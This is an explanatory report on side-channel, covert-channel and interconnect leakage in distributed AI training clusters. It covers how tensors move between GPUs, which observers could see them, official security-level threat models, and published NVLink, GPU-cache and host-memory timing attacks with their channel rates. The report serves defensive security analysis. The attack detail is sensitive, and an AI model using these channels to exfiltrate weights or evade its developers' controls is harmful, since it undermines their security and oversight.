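# Side-channel and interconnect leakage in distributed AI training clusters: who could observe it and what they could recover

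## How a training cluster moves tensors, and what counts as a leak

Side-channel and interconnect leakage in AI training is the escape of information about a model, its training data or the training run. The information escapes either through the links between a cluster's processors or through physical by-products of the computation, such as timing, power draw and electromagnetic emissions. Training relies on these links because large models no longer fit on one processor. At 2 bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets) fills about 200 GB. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, estimates that training often takes an additional four to ten times that much memory. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual processor for this work, holds tens or at most hundreds of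 gigabytes. Developers therefore divide a model among hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which exchange blocks of numbers, called tensors, throughout the run.

What an observer can learn from those exchanges depends on which tensor crosses which link and whether the observer reads the tensor's values or only detects the transfer.

### From the GPU outward

Data leave a GPU by one of two routes. PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose bus that joins GPUs, host processors, storage drives and network cards inside a server. NVLink is NVIDIA's dedicated GPU-to-GPU link and is far faster. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation has 900 GB/s in each direction over NVLink, against 100 GB/s through the network card that connects it to everything further away. On boards of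 eight GPUs, NVLink stops at the edge of the server. In Blackwell rack systems it joins 72 GPUs into one domain, so the fast traffic also runs between servers.

Traffic bound for other servers goes through the network card, usually by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed version 2.19 of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for GPU communication, and found that the card can access GPU memory directly only if the card and the GPU are on the same PCIe switch. Otherwise the library stages the data in the server's main memory, as it also does for small messages in its low-latency mode. The paper treats this as a question of speed, but software with enough privilege on the host could also read the staged copies.

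After leaving the card, data passes through network switches. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes one cluster in detail. Each server holds eight GPUs connected by NVLink. Two servers share a rack and a switch, 192 racks make a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and eight pods in one building make a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. Meta used up to 16,000 of them to train the largest Llama 3 model. The network provides only a seventh of its full bandwidth between pods, so Meta's job scheduler tries to keep traffic within a pod.

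All of this is the backend network, which carries the training computation. Clusters also have a frontend network, which carries training data in, checkpoints (saved copies of the model's state) out to storage, and logs and management traffic. Meta's storage for Llama 3 used 7,500 servers. Some training runs span multiple sites. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralized training, discusses INTELLECT-1, a community-driven run whose nodes recover from interruptions by fetching checkpoints from one another. This presumably puts the model's state on links that no single operator controls.

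Some of these links are much easier to read than others. Avesani and colleagues note that standard packet-capture tools work on RDMA traffic over Ethernet because it travels in ordinary internet packets. Inspecting PCIe or NVLink takes specialised hardware, and NVLink's low-level format is proprietary.

### One training step

Training text reaches the GPUs as tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is called the hidden size. In the forward pass, these vectors go through a stack of layers, and the values that one layer passes to the next are called activations. The model then predicts the next token at every position, and a loss measures how far off the predictions were. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse to compute each weight's gradient, which measures how the loss would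 change if that weight changed. GPUs that have processed different text then combine their gradients, and the optimizer uses the result to adjust the weights, which completes one training step.

A training step usually covers one to ten million tokens; for Llama 3 it was 16 million. No GPU can process that many at once, so each works through its share in slices (micro-batches), adds up the gradients, and joins the gradient exchange only at the end. The next step repeats the same operations on new text. Traffic therefore comes in bursts, with almost none in between while the GPUs compute. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured bursts and gaps of regular, repeating length in models of up to 145 billion parameters.

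### What each form of parallelism sends

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. Once per step, the GPUs exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight, over the links between them.

Sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only a piece of the weights on each GPU. A GPU has to collect the missing pieces from the others before it can compute. The weights therefore cross the network, typically once before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, and the gradients are sent afterward. Total traffic is about one and a half times that of plain data parallelism. Meta avoided the second collection for Llama 3 by keeping the gathered weights in memory after the forward pass.

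Tensor parallelism splits each layer across a group of GPUs. A layer consists mostly of multiplications by large matrices, and each GPU gets a slice of every matrix. Each GPU computes a partial sum of the layer's output, and the group has to add these partial sums before the computation can continue. The group does this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, and more often if the GPUs recompute activations to save memory. Engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group on GPUs connected by NVLink, because a slower link would delay every layer.

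Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different GPUs. GPUs holding adjacent groups exchange point-to-point messages, sending activations forward and the gradients of those activations back. These messages are small and infrequent enough to go over the network.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks one or a few of many sub-networks ("experts") for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so token vectors travel to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and the results travel back. Li, Liu and colleagues could calculate the number and size of the messages in a dense model, one without experts, from its architecture and configuration without running anything, but in an expert model the amount of data sent to each destination depends on the text. The return traffic still mirrors the outward traffic, and the backward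 pass repeats both. NVIDIA's *NCCL EP* (2026) presents a library for these exchanges. In the mode meant for training, GPUs in one NVLink domain bundle their tokens before sending any to another server, which complicates matters for anyone watching the network.

Real training runs combine these forms of parallelism. Meta put tensor parallelism innermost, within the server, and data parallelism outermost, because data parallelism tolerates delay best. This placement largely determines what someone at a switch can observe. In the dense models of 39 to 145 billion parameters that Li, Liu and colleagues measured, tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of all bytes. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which presents a monitoring system for a shared training platform, points out that this traffic stays inside the machine, where no network switch can record it. The remaining traffic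 is small but includes the gradients. The 99% figure comes from setups with few data-parallel copies, and it would presumably be lower where sharded weights also cross the network.

Weights also move outside the training step. Saving a checkpoint copies all of them. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and then learns from how well it did, the generation software needs updated weights for each round of generation. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes such a run on 576 GPUs. At the start of every step, the developers gathered the training weights and wrote them into shared memory for the generation software to load.

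### How a ring works

Libraries commonly add up a tensor across a group of GPUs by passing chunks of it around a ring, because if every GPU sent its copy to every other GPU, the traffic would grow roughly with the square of the group's size. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) illustrates the ring with three GPUs. Each GPU splits its gradient into three chunks, a, b and c. GPU 0 sends its a to GPU 1, GPU 1 sends its b to GPU 2, and GPU 2 sends its c to GPU 0. Each receiver adds its own version of the chunk and passes the sum to the next GPU. After two rounds, GPU 2 holds the complete sum of a, GPU 0 that of b and GPU 1 that of c.

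Engineers call this half of the operation a reduce-scatter. In the other half, a ring all-gather, the GPUs pass the finished chunks along the ring for two more rounds, copying instead of adding, until every GPU has all three. The two halves together make an all-reduce. Sharded data parallelism uses an all-gather on its own to collect its weights. Each GPU sends its piece to the next GPU and forwards the pieces it receives from the previous one.

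With p GPUs and a tensor of M bytes, each half of the all-reduce takes p − 1 rounds, during which each GPU sends (p − 1)/p × M bytes. Over the full all-reduce, each GPU sends 2(p − 1)/p × M bytes, which approaches 2M as p grows.

The link from GPU 0 to GPU 1 first carries GPU 0's own chunk a, with no other GPU's gradient mixed in. It then carries chunk c summed over GPUs 2 and 0, followed by the finished sums of b and a. One link therefore carries raw, partly summed and fully summed gradients within the same operation, and the difference matters to anyone trying to reconstruct training text from a gradient.

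Besides rings, NCCL has tree-shaped schedules, which need fewer rounds and suit small tensors. Some switches can add the numbers themselves instead of only forwarding packets. NCCL also cuts each tensor into chunks, and Meta spread the traffic between any two GPUs over 16 separate flows, so an observer has to add up many fragments to get the size of the original tensor.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

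The table applies the formulas above to a dense model with 70 billion parameters, a hidden size of 8,192 and 2-byte values. The full gradient and the full set of weights are each 70 billion × 2 bytes, or 140 GB. The activations for 8,192 tokens are 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 = 134,217,728 bytes, or about 134 MB. The last row is for a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with the same hidden size that sends each token to one expert and spreads the tokens evenly.

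| Parallelism | What crosses the links | When | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 140 GB; in a ring of eight, each GPU sends 245 GB |
| Sharded data | Weights, then gradients | Weights before each pass, gradients after the backward pass | 140 GB each time; in a ring of eight, each GPU sends about 368 GB in all |
| Tensor | Partial layer sums | Four times per layer for every 8,192 tokens | 134 MB each time |
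| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per boundary for every 8,192 tokens | 134 MB each way |
| Expert | Token vectors | Four times per expert layer for every 8,192 tokens on a GPU | About 117 MB leaves each of eight GPUs each time |

The full 140 GB rarely crosses a single link. With eight-way tensor parallelism and four pipeline stages, each GPU handles one thirty-second of the weights, so its share of the gradient is 4.4 GB. Meta exchanged Llama 3's gradients at 4 bytes per value, which would raise the total here to 280 GB. Checkpoints are larger. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, uses 912 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model in its storage tests, or about 13 bytes per parameter, presumably because the file also holds the optimizer's state.

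At the nominal Blackwell speeds, 134 MB takes about 0.15 milliseconds over NVLink and 1.3 milliseconds through the network card, while 140 GB takes 1.4 seconds through the same card. An observer needs a clock that resolves milliseconds or better to tell individual pipeline messages apart, but much cruder instruments can detect a gradient exchange of many gigabytes.

### Side channels, covert channels, interception and telemetry

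A side channel is an unintended, measurable effect of a computation, such as its duration, power draw or traffic volume, from which an observer can infer something secret. A covert channel is a hidden link over which one party sends a secret it already holds to a cooperating party. Direct interception means reading the data itself from a link or bus. Telemetry consists of the readings that hardware or management software routinely reports, such as power, temperature and bytes transferred. It is not itself a leak, but it can supply the measurements for one.

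Reading the byte counter in a network card can be ordinary telemetry or a side channel, depending on what the operator infers from it. An operator who reads it to see whether a link is full is using telemetry as intended. If the same operator rents the machines to a customer who keeps the model's design private, and works out the design from the counter, the counter is a side channel. The operator had every right to read it, but the customer never agreed to reveal the design. Jiang and colleagues were in this position when customers of their platform withheld their configurations, and the team reconstructed how each job divided its work from switch records of sizes, times and addresses. This still counts as a side channel, even though they did it to find out why jobs were running slowly.

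The information an observer uses, rather than the equipment, determines whether a leak is direct interception or a side channel. A tap on an encrypted link is interception in the everyday sense, but it yields only scrambled contents and the sizes and times of the messages. The eavesdropper has to infer anything about the model from these, so for the model's secrets the tap is a side channel. It becomes direct interception if the eavesdropper obtains the key. A switch port that mirrors traffic intercepts the tensors if it copies whole packets from an unencrypted link, but supports a side channel if it keeps only flow records.

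Side channels and covert channels can rely on the same physical effect. A training job that fills a shared link delays other users' messages. Another user who times those delays and infers that somebody is training is using a side channel. If malicious code inside the job, which can already read the weights, creates the delays in a pattern that an accomplice can decode, the channel is covert. The sender in a covert channel chooses a signal that is easy to receive, so a high transmission rate in an experiment with two cooperating programs is weak evidence of how much an outsider could infer from a job that is not trying to communicate.

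Two more cases are hard to classify. Computing training text from captured gradients involves inference, but it counts as direct interception followed by a calculation because it starts from the contents of a message rather than a by-product. Copying a checkpoint from a storage server without permission is file theft, while reading the same checkpoint off the cable on its way there is interception.

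### The secrets, from smallest to largest

The secrets that could leak differ greatly in size, and size largely determines which kind of leak could carry them. The smallest is whether training is happening, which is a single bit. The schedule (when the run began, how long a step takes, when it stopped or restarted) is a handful of timestamps. The model's structure (its number of layers, its hidden size, whether it uses experts and how the GPUs divide the work) would fit in a short configuration file. The training data come next, and the weights come last.

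The weights are by far the largest secret when measured by the smallest amount worth stealing, although a whole training corpus is bigger. Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which is 60 TB at 4 bytes per token. But a single document of a few kilobytes may be worth stealing, whereas a tenth of a model's weights probably does not make a working model. A side channel that leaked a kilobyte per second would need more than four years to transmit 140 GB of weights, and training would keep changing them in the meantime. Direct interception is much faster. If eight GPUs in separate servers gather sharded weights around a ring, seven-eighths of the model passes over each link, which takes a little over a second at 100 GB/s.

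## Who could observe a cluster, and from where

Reading weights off a ring at 100 GB/s requires being on the ring, and very few people are. Many more can time their own messages through a shared switch or read a power meter. The costs of these positions can be compared only roughly, because published threat models give budgets for whole operations, not individual signals.

### Observers who run code on the cluster

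A co-tenant is another customer whose programs run on the same server. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that data centers may even divide single accelerators among customers to keep them busy. An observer can become a co-tenant by paying a rental fee, but the cloud's scheduling software picks the machine, so an observer targeting a particular developer may have to rent repeatedly before landing on the same server. The co-tenant can then time its own work and notice when a neighbour slows it down, and researchers have measured such leakage over NVLink even between separate virtual machines in a public cloud. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that if nobody clears a GPU's memory between jobs, the next customer could directly read remnants of the previous one's data.

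A tenant on the same network has its own servers and shares only switches and cables with the developer. The switches deliver only packets addressed to it, so it can't see the contents or destinations of anyone else's traffic, but it can still measure delay. This position probably costs more than sharing a server, because the tenant's own messages have to cross the same busy links as the training run's.

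An attacker can get inside a single-owner cluster without renting capacity by compromising a job the owner was going to run anyway. Guo and Tomlinson cite a case from December 2022, when attackers used a malicious package called torchtriton against PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models. Malicious code inside a job can read whatever that job handles, including the tensors if the job is the training run. It can observe the cluster's other jobs as a co-tenant could, perhaps with better telemetry, since companies tend to show their own staff more than they show customers.

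### Observers who operate, enter or supply the building

The cloud operator, or an administrator working for it, can observe a cluster with the access it already has. Servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. It runs independently of the operating system, reports power draw, temperature and fan speed, and connects to a separate management network. The operator also has switch records of the kind Jiang and colleagues used to reconstruct their customers' jobs. An operator who controls the host can also read any tensors staged in main memory, unless confidential computing prevents it. Someone who breaks into a BMC can see some of the same data. Guo and Tomlinson list insecure remote interfaces among the known weaknesses of these controllers, along with ways to move from the controller to the server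 itself.

An intruder or insider who attaches hardware has to enter the building at least once. A device on a network cable can copy packets, but copying traffic from PCIe or NVLink is much harder. A current sensor on one server's power cable, or an antenna inside the rack, can pick up that server's signal without those of thousands of others mixed in, which is a large advantage over measuring from outside the building. The device may be cheap, and most of the cost is in recruiting or placing someone who can reach the rack.

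A supplier can alter hardware before delivery so that it observes the cluster from inside. Guo and Tomlinson name servers, accelerators and networking gear as targets for states, and blame the rush for AI hardware for a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. What the supplier can observe depends on which part it alters. A network card handles messages, a power supply could record power consumption, and an accelerator has the unencrypted weights in its memory. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, that a backdoor installed during chip manufacture would bypass all other protections. Altering hardware before delivery is probably the most expensive way to observe a cluster, and the altered part still needs some way to send out the data it collects.

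### Observers outside the building, and inspectors

An electricity supplier, or anyone with a sensor on the site's power feed, can measure the building's total power consumption, which combines the training run with cooling and every other job. Someone nearby with an antenna also has trouble isolating the run, because the emissions of thousands of GPUs overlap and weaken with distance.

An observer can tap the fibre between sites, outside their perimeters. The tap is useful only when a developer trains across several sites or copies checkpoints between them, but then a single cable may carry gradients or a whole model.

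An inspector monitors by agreement, for instance to verify that a site is keeping to a limit on training. Getting access takes more negotiation than money, and the agreement could cover anything from a power meter to full switch records. Guo and Tomlinson favour building continuous monitoring into data centers from the start, partly to create trust among users, operators and exporters. The inspector may want to know only whether a large training run is happening, but the developer has to worry about what else the readings reveal and who might steal them from the inspector.

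The entries in the table follow from each observer's access. They do not measure how much anyone has recovered from a signal.

| Observer | Timing and contention | Traffic sizes and times | Telemetry | Power and emissions | Message contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant on the same server | Yes | Partly, through delays or exposed counters | Only what the cloud shows customers | Only through telemetry | Only if isolation fails |
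| Tenant on the same network | Yes, at shared switches | Partly, through delays | No | No | No |
| Compromised internal job | Yes | Its own job's; others' through delays | Depends on permissions | Only through telemetry | Its own job's |
| Cloud operator or administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless encrypted or isolated |
| Intruder or insider with hardware | On the tapped link | On the tapped link | No | Yes, at close range | If the tapped link is unencrypted |
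| Supplier of altered hardware | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | Depends on the part | Yes, from an altered accelerator |
| Observer on the power feed | No | No | No | Total for the site | No |
| Observer nearby | No | No | No | Weak, mixed emissions | No |
| Observer on a link between sites | On that link | Yes, on that link | No | No | If unencrypted |
| Inspector by agreement | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | As agreed | Presumably not |

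### Does it help to have the machines to yourself?

The largest training runs fill the servers they use, and one might conclude that co-tenant attacks are a problem for smaller customers. The argument needs four premises:

1. No outsider's program runs on the same servers.
2. No outsider has access to the networks that connect those servers.
3. Every other job on the cluster is trustworthy, because the developer owns it.
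4. The developer's secrets are exposed only during the large run.

A training job on 16,000 GPUs is unlikely to share a server with another customer, because it has no reason to use only part of a server and tensor parallelism typically occupies all of a server's GPUs anyway. On rented hardware, however, another customer may have used the same server earlier. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer who rents a bare machine, with full control of it, could tamper with the firmware that starts it, and that such tampering can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. This would be an ordinary compromise rather than a side channel, but it could let a former tenant observe the current job.

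The premise about networks is weaker. Training Llama 3 left at least a third of Meta's cluster free for other work on the same network, where contention is most likely on the lower-bandwidth links between pods. Meta built the cluster for itself, so the neighbours were presumably other Meta teams. In a rented cloud they could be other customers, and the platform that Jiang and colleagues monitored did host training for outside customers. A frontier developer might insist on separate switches for its backend traffic, but it would still have to ask about storage and about the management network, which belongs to the operator in a rented cloud. An intruder on the management network can read the power draw of a dedicated server as easily as that of a shared one.

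The premise about internal jobs is the hardest to justify, both because of the torchtriton attack and because developers increasingly let AI models write and run experiments. Thiergart and colleagues plan for such experiments even in their high-security design, where they run without full human review, in confined environments away from the machines that hold the weights. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders for a similar reason.

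An attacker with code inside the cluster often has better options than timing messages, such as stealing passwords and copying files. A side channel becomes worth the trouble when access controls work and the attacker's job cannot open another team's files. Security advice encourages developers to restrict access in this way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report on protecting research know-how, makes compartmentalization (dividing information so that few people know all of it) its central principle. Teams that follow it lose access to one another's information, but their jobs still share switches. An attacker who uses a side channel must then get the findings out, which is difficult if the cluster has no outside connection.

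A co-tenant could learn a model's structure without sharing hardware with its training run, but this would not reveal the run's schedule. A model keeps the same number of layers and hidden size when it serves customers, and a small experiment may test the design that the large run will use. These workloads need fewer GPUs than the large run and are more likely to run on shared hardware.

The argument rules out observation by a stranger on the same server during a large run. How far it applies to a tenant on the same network depends on the rental contract. It does not apply to a compromised internal job or to anyone on the management network.

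### What official and expert threat models cover

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 most professional opportunists, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 most standard operations by the leading state institutions, and level 5 those institutions' top-priority operations. Level 2 includes encrypting weights in transit but doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 is therefore the first to cover a technician who plants a device, and the first to include routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. RAND also recommends that developers at level 3 secure the whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

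The benchmark addresses emissions at level 4, which includes protection against "the simplest of TEMPEST attacks". TEMPEST is the US government's name for the problem of equipment leaking information through its emissions. RAND lists this measure under weight storage, but the emissions most relevant to a training run come from the GPUs as they compute.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's 2024 levels to algorithmic know-how without replacing them. Their report may be the better guide to side channels, because know-how is compact. They stress that it can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation or a visible screen, and a model's structure can be described about as briefly. The experts they consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers of every capability, so an observer who wants to know how many layers a model has may have more success getting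 an employee to talk than using a side channel.

Thiergart and colleagues describe RAND's security level 5 (SL5) in more detail. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They name side-channel attacks among the threats and want accelerators to protect a model even if the attacker already controls the host, taps the links between accelerators or attacks the chips physically. They also address radio emissions and power-line analysis for every area that houses the protected network, a broader scope than RAND's level 4 measure, which applies to weight storage.

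They say that how much of this a developer needs depends on what it is protecting. They distinguish the theft of weights and cryptographic keys from wider threats that include sabotage and the theft of algorithms. Keys belong with the weights because a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, small enough to leak through a very slow side channel, and it could be used to decrypt all the traffic on a link. A developer that protects only its weights and keys might still leave the structure of its models exposed.

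The SL5 document is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It leaves open how much shielding racks need and how to isolate power and cooling shared by several secure areas. It also does not describe current practice, since frontier developers' best practices do not reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Guo and Tomlinson treat shared clusters as the normal case. The threats they list include side channels, data leaks between tenants, and resource contention, but they don't estimate what any of these would reveal. They write at one point that side-channel attacks could compromise the "integrity" of AI work, although such attacks usually threaten confidentiality. Their draft excludes the building, its power and cooling, and its staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. It therefore does not cover observers on the power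 feed or in the car park.

One argument about training across several sites is that connecting data centers exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends. The example given is Microsoft's network of dedicated fibre. That fibre is not public in the ordinary sense, but it runs a long way outside any site's perimeter, which is enough to make a tap possible.

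Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter response to the same threat, forbidding direct network connections between the enclaves that hold weights at different sites. They are unsure whether even several encryption devices in series could secure a long-distance link against a state. Large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible, and raise the possibility of exchanging gradients on such media once a day instead of at every step.

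NIST published its draft on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. The version history for Guo and Tomlinson's document showed no revision as of August 24. Private companies don't have to follow the draft, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts, and this one may too once it is final.

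## Timing and contention on shared links

A tenant that cannot read its neighbours' packets can still detect delays in its own. Contention is the delay that one user causes another by using the same link, cache or memory at the same time. A program can measure it without special permission by repeatedly timing its own work. Researchers have used such timings to tell programs apart very accurately, but mostly on GPUs that NVIDIA introduced in 2016 and 2017, and mostly by choosing among programs they had recorded beforehand. How far these results apply to a large training run is uncertain.

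### How traffic becomes delay

A link has a maximum rate. When two users together exceed it, some data has to wait, and both users' transfers take longer. An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly copying a block of known size across the link and recording how long each copy takes.

Suppose a link carries 50 GB/s and the attacker copies 10 MB at a time. On an idle link, each copy takes 0.2 milliseconds. If a copy takes 0.3 milliseconds, the attacker is getting about 33 GB/s, and other users are presumably using the remaining 17 GB/s. In general, if a copy of S bytes takes t seconds over a link with a capacity of C bytes per second, other users are probably sending about C − S/t bytes per second.

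The estimate assumes that the attacker uses all the capacity others leave, and it fails on a very busy link. If the hardware divides the link evenly between two users, the attacker's share never falls below 25 GB/s, so during any single copy the attacker can't distinguish a victim trying to use 25 GB/s from one trying to use 50 GB/s. An attacker who keeps the link full also slows the victim down, which an operator looking for slow jobs might notice.

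Short copies disturb the victim less, but they are worse at measuring throughput. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, timed 256-byte copies between two V100 GPUs. A copy took 28,356 clock cycles over an idle NVLink connection and 68,368 when another program was moving 1.25 MB. At any likely clock speed, the idle copy's rate was less than 30 MB/s, around a thousandth of what the link can carry, so nearly all of the time presumably went into starting the copy. The attacker could see that the link was busy, but not how much data was crossing it. A long copy measures throughput better, but it averages out any changes in traffic that are shorter than the copy.

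Training traffic is slow enough for this kind of measurement. By timing copies that last 0.2 milliseconds, an observer could in principle detect both the 1.3-millisecond pipeline messages of a 70-billion-parameter model and its much longer gradient exchanges, if the copies and the training traffic crossed the same link.

### Timing NVLink and reading its counters

Zhang and colleagues first used the delay as a covert channel. The sender signaled a 1 by making a large copy and a 0 by staying idle, while the receiver timed its own small copies. The channel carried 45.5 kilobits per second, with 3.22% of bits wrong. *Beyond the Bridge* (2025), the version of the paper listed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives 33 kilobits per second in its abstract. The reason for the difference is unclear.

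To test for a side channel, the researchers repeatedly timed NVLink transfers while one of four molecular-dynamics benchmarks ran. The four traces look different when plotted, but the researchers left automatic classification for later. This shows that NVLink delays vary with the program using the link. It is weak evidence about training, because the comparison was made by eye and covered only four programs, none of which was a neural network.

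Researchers published a much more extensive set of NVLink tests in March 2025. They used a local DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight GPUs (P100s in this case), and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. They tested fingerprinting, which means identifying a workload by matching its trace to traces of known workloads. They recorded 50 traces of each of 18 applications. Ten of these were small deep-learning models, trained with data parallelism on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images. This is probably the closest that published work has come to spying on distributed training through NVLink contention.

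The best result, with two GPUs on the Google machine, was an F1 score of 97.78%. F1 combines precision (the share of a classifier's identifications that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). Random guessing among 18 equally common applications would score about 6%.

Small data-parallel models might be easy to tell apart, because the size of each gradient burst roughly gives the number of weights and the gap between bursts gives the computing time. Models that differ in either should leave different traces, so a classifier could distinguish them very well without learning anything about how their layers are arranged.

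The traces came from timed transfers and from NVLink's performance counters, which are hardware registers that count the data sent and received over a link. An attacker who reads a counter twice and divides the difference by the elapsed time gets the link's throughput directly, without sending anything or slowing the victim.

Link traffic counters expose other users' traffic because they count every byte on the link, regardless of which program sent it. An attacker who is sending nothing can attribute the whole total to others, and one who is sending can subtract its own traffic. Separate counters for each program would not leak in this way. Restricting access to the counters removes this leak, but an attacker can still measure contention delays with any sufficiently fine clock.

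In the fingerprinting attacks, the attacker and the victim shared a virtual machine. A cloud customer normally has a virtual machine to itself, so the high score applies more to a compromised internal job, or to colleagues who share a server, than to a stranger renting capacity.

The researchers found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud and used it to identify which character a victim was rendering in Blender, a 3D rendering program. The attack needed the cloud's scheduler to place both virtual machines on the same physical server, and it needed recordings of the candidate characters for comparison. This makes an attack by a stranger more credible, but rendering is very different from training, and the deep-learning results come from a different setting.

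### Watching another GPU's cache

An attacker can also use NVLink to observe a GPU that is sending nothing over it. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2023) found that DGX servers cache data on the GPU whose memory holds it, even when another GPU requests it. A program on one GPU can therefore fill part of a second GPU's cache by reserving memory there and reading it, without running on the second GPU.

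All the processors on a GPU share a small, fast store called the L2 cache, which holds 4 MB on the P100. The attacker fills part of it with its own data, waits, and reads the data again. If the read is slow, another program has pushed the data out. In the covert-channel tests, reads took about 630 clock cycles when the data was still in the cache and about 950 when it was gone. Repeating this across hundreds of places in the cache gives a picture of the victim's memory activity over time.

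With a cooperating sender, the channel carried 3.95 MB/s at a 1.3% error rate. That is about 700 times the higher of the two rates in *Beyond the Bridge*, mainly because each read takes far less time than a whole copy.

To test fingerprinting, Dutta and colleagues used six sample programs from NVIDIA's software toolkit, including vector addition, matrix multiplication and a histogram. They recorded each program 1,500 times, kept 1,200 of those recordings for testing, and identified the right program in 99.91% of tests. These programs are short and each does one thing, so they are much easier to tell apart than two language models that spend most of their time on matrix multiplication.

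Their other experiment is the one that comes nearest to recovering a model's structure. The victim trained a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST, and the attacker tried to learn how many neurons (units that each compute one value) the layer had. The attacker counted how often the victim pushed its data out of the cache:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
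| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The number of misses rises with the size of the layer, so an attacker who knows that the layer has one of these four sizes can probably tell which. Recovering an unknown size would be harder, because between 256 and 512 neurons each extra neuron adds fewer than six misses on average. The paper gives no error rate or run-to-run variation for this test, but a variation of 1% in the larger counts would obscure a difference of about 18 neurons. The plots also showed that training made two passes over the data, so the attack reveals something about the training schedule.

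Dutta and colleagues describe both side-channel attacks as proofs of concept and developed them with no other programs using the cache. They suggest that an attacker could keep other programs off the GPU by occupying its spare resources, but concede that this is harder when the attacker wants to leave the victim undisturbed.

### Contention in the server's main memory

Tenants on separate GPUs may share the host's main memory even if they share no NVLink connection. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes an attack that needs neither NVLink nor performance counters. When a GPU reads or writes main memory, the server first looks up the address translation in tables that are also stored there. Both tenants' data and lookups can pass through the same memory controller. The attacker times accesses to its own buffer, and they slow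 down when the victim causes many lookups.

Unusually, the delay the attacker measures varies with the number of distinct memory pages the victim touches rather than with throughput, so the attacker learns something about how the victim uses memory. With the two tenants on separate memory controllers, the attacker could only guess, which supports this explanation.

The channel is very slow, and two cooperating tenants could exchange only 20 bits per second. In tests on vLLM and LMCache, which companies use to serve language models, the signal disappeared whenever traffic came in bursts and worked only while a GPU moved data to main memory continuously. Training traffic is also bursty, and much of it never touches main memory, so this attack probably wouldn't detect an ordinary training step. It might still work on a job that constantly keeps part of its state in main memory because the GPU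 lacks space, or during a long checkpoint write.

*Congesting Distributed AI Within the Host Network* (Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, provides some evidence on which training jobs interact with other workloads on the same server. Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson tried to slow training down and did not try to learn anything from it. Their attacker ran on the same server as the victim and flooded either main memory or the link between the server's two processors.

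A Transformer (the usual design for language models) that continually fetched data from main memory slowed down most when the attacker flooded that memory. A second Transformer kept its data on the GPUs, which exchanged it directly. Flooding main memory had no effect on this model, but flooding the link between the processors slowed it down. Several other attempts failed, including some in which the attacker generated its own GPU-to-GPU traffic. Training a graph neural network took up to 3.3 times as long under attack.

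The attacker is presumably delayed wherever the victim is, so these results suggest where an attacker could take measurements. When an efficient training job keeps its tensors on the GPUs, a program in main memory has few delays to measure. The servers had A40 and L4 GPUs, which are cheaper than those used for frontier training and lack the same dense NVLink connections, so the route between the two processors mattered more than it would on a large training server.

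The covert channels discussed so far differ in speed by a factor of more than a million. The row for NVLink with parallel transfers comes from the March 2025 tests.

| What the sender and receiver share | Rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache of one GPU, reached over NVLink | 31.6 Mbit/s | 1.3% |
| NVLink, parallel transfers | 70.6 kbit/s | 4.78% |
| NVLink, single transfers | 45.5 or 33 kbit/s | 3.22% (for the 45.5 figure) |
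| Host memory controller | 20 bit/s | Near zero |

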